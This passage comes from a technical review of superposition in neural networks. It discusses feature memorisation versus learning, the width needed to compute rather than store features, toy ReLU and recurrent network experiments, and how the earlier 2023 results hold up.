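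The 2023 experiments also treated all features alike. With unequal features, the switch from memorising to learning features should be less sharp. If Adam Jermyn's rule of about ten occurrences applied to each feature separately, with 10,000 features and α = 1, learning the rarest feature would require a dataset 10,000 times as large as learning the most common one. A language model could therefore learn common features while still memorising passages that contain rare ones.

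### Computing takes more room than storing

The toy network only has to return its input, whereas a language model has to compute new features from the ones it has, such as a feature that is present only when two others are. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proof Shi and colleagues summarise, found that computing such features requires a much wider network than storing them.

The limit comes from counting bits. If a network must compute D of these pairings and output them in an order set by its weights, there are D! possible orders, so the weights must hold about D log₂ D bits to specify one. A layer of width m has about m² weights, and at fixed precision each holds a fixed number of bits. Ignoring constants, a network 1,000 neurons wide could compute about 100,000 pairings, while the number of sparse features it could store grows exponentially with width. The limit applies to an architecture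 that must handle every possible order, so a particular task may need fewer bits.

Small networks don't always learn to share neurons when they have to compute. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

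Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a similar network without the mixing. With squared error, the loss that produces superposition in the storage task, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises the large errors on dropped features more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. So computation in superposition can emerge from training, but in this task it depended on the loss function.

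### Separate weights, more layers and more dimensions

Using one matrix both to compress and to reconstruct seems to be a fairly harmless simplification. If a network without a ReLU stores 10,000 features as arrows of length 1, spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a separate readout matrix can cut the error to a tenth simply by dividing every reading by ten. A network with tied weights can get the same result by shortening its arrows. This comparison doesn't cover networks with a ReLU, but Marius Hobbhahn found the same bump in test loss in a ReLU network with separate weights.

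Adding layers creates a new problem because interference in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a deep network that follows each computing layer with an error-correcting layer. Superposition could therefore persist through many layers, but their construction doesn't guarantee that training would find such weights. They also showed that every pairing of two features can be read from suitable random layers, so being able to read a feature from a hidden layer doesn't prove that later layers use it.

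Holding features for later use also takes up room. Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, to repeat each input after a delay. With two hidden dimensions and no delay, the best known solution was again a pentagon of five features. The number of features fell to three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays.

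The restriction to two dimensions matters most for memorising. The polygon construction works in any number of dimensions, but in the plane it needs a squared length of about 5 million to store 10,000 examples. If 10,000 examples have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, even the closest pair has an overlap of only about 0.17. A squared length of 1.2 is then enough if no two examples share a feature. Doubling the number of examples would roughly double the total squared weight, compared with an eightfold increase in the plane. The huge weights that may cause the peak in test loss could therefore result mostly from crowding examples into a plane.

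### Two early reservations

When the 2023 paper came out, one reader noted that its results seemed sensitive to hyperparameters, especially with few hidden dimensions. The reader was also not yet convinced that work on superposition applied much in practice.

The first concern was justified, because the disorder between memorising and learning features turned out to be a training failure. Wider networks are more reliable when they only store features. Liu and colleagues got the same final losses with batches four times as large and with four times as many training steps, and Guo and colleagues found little difference between random seeds. The problem remains in very narrow networks and in tasks that require computation. In the experiments with delays, only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had the kind of geometry that Sharma and colleagues analysed, depending on the settings.

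The second concern now has a partial answer for features. A language model's output head fits far more tokens than it has dimensions, and the loss falls with width at nearly the predicted rate. This work does not answer the concern for data-point features. The toy networks of Liu and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues had nothing to memorise. A dictionary could contain a latent for a single memorised passage, but the usual test checks whether a description predicts when a latent is active, which would not distinguish such a latent from one for a shared property.
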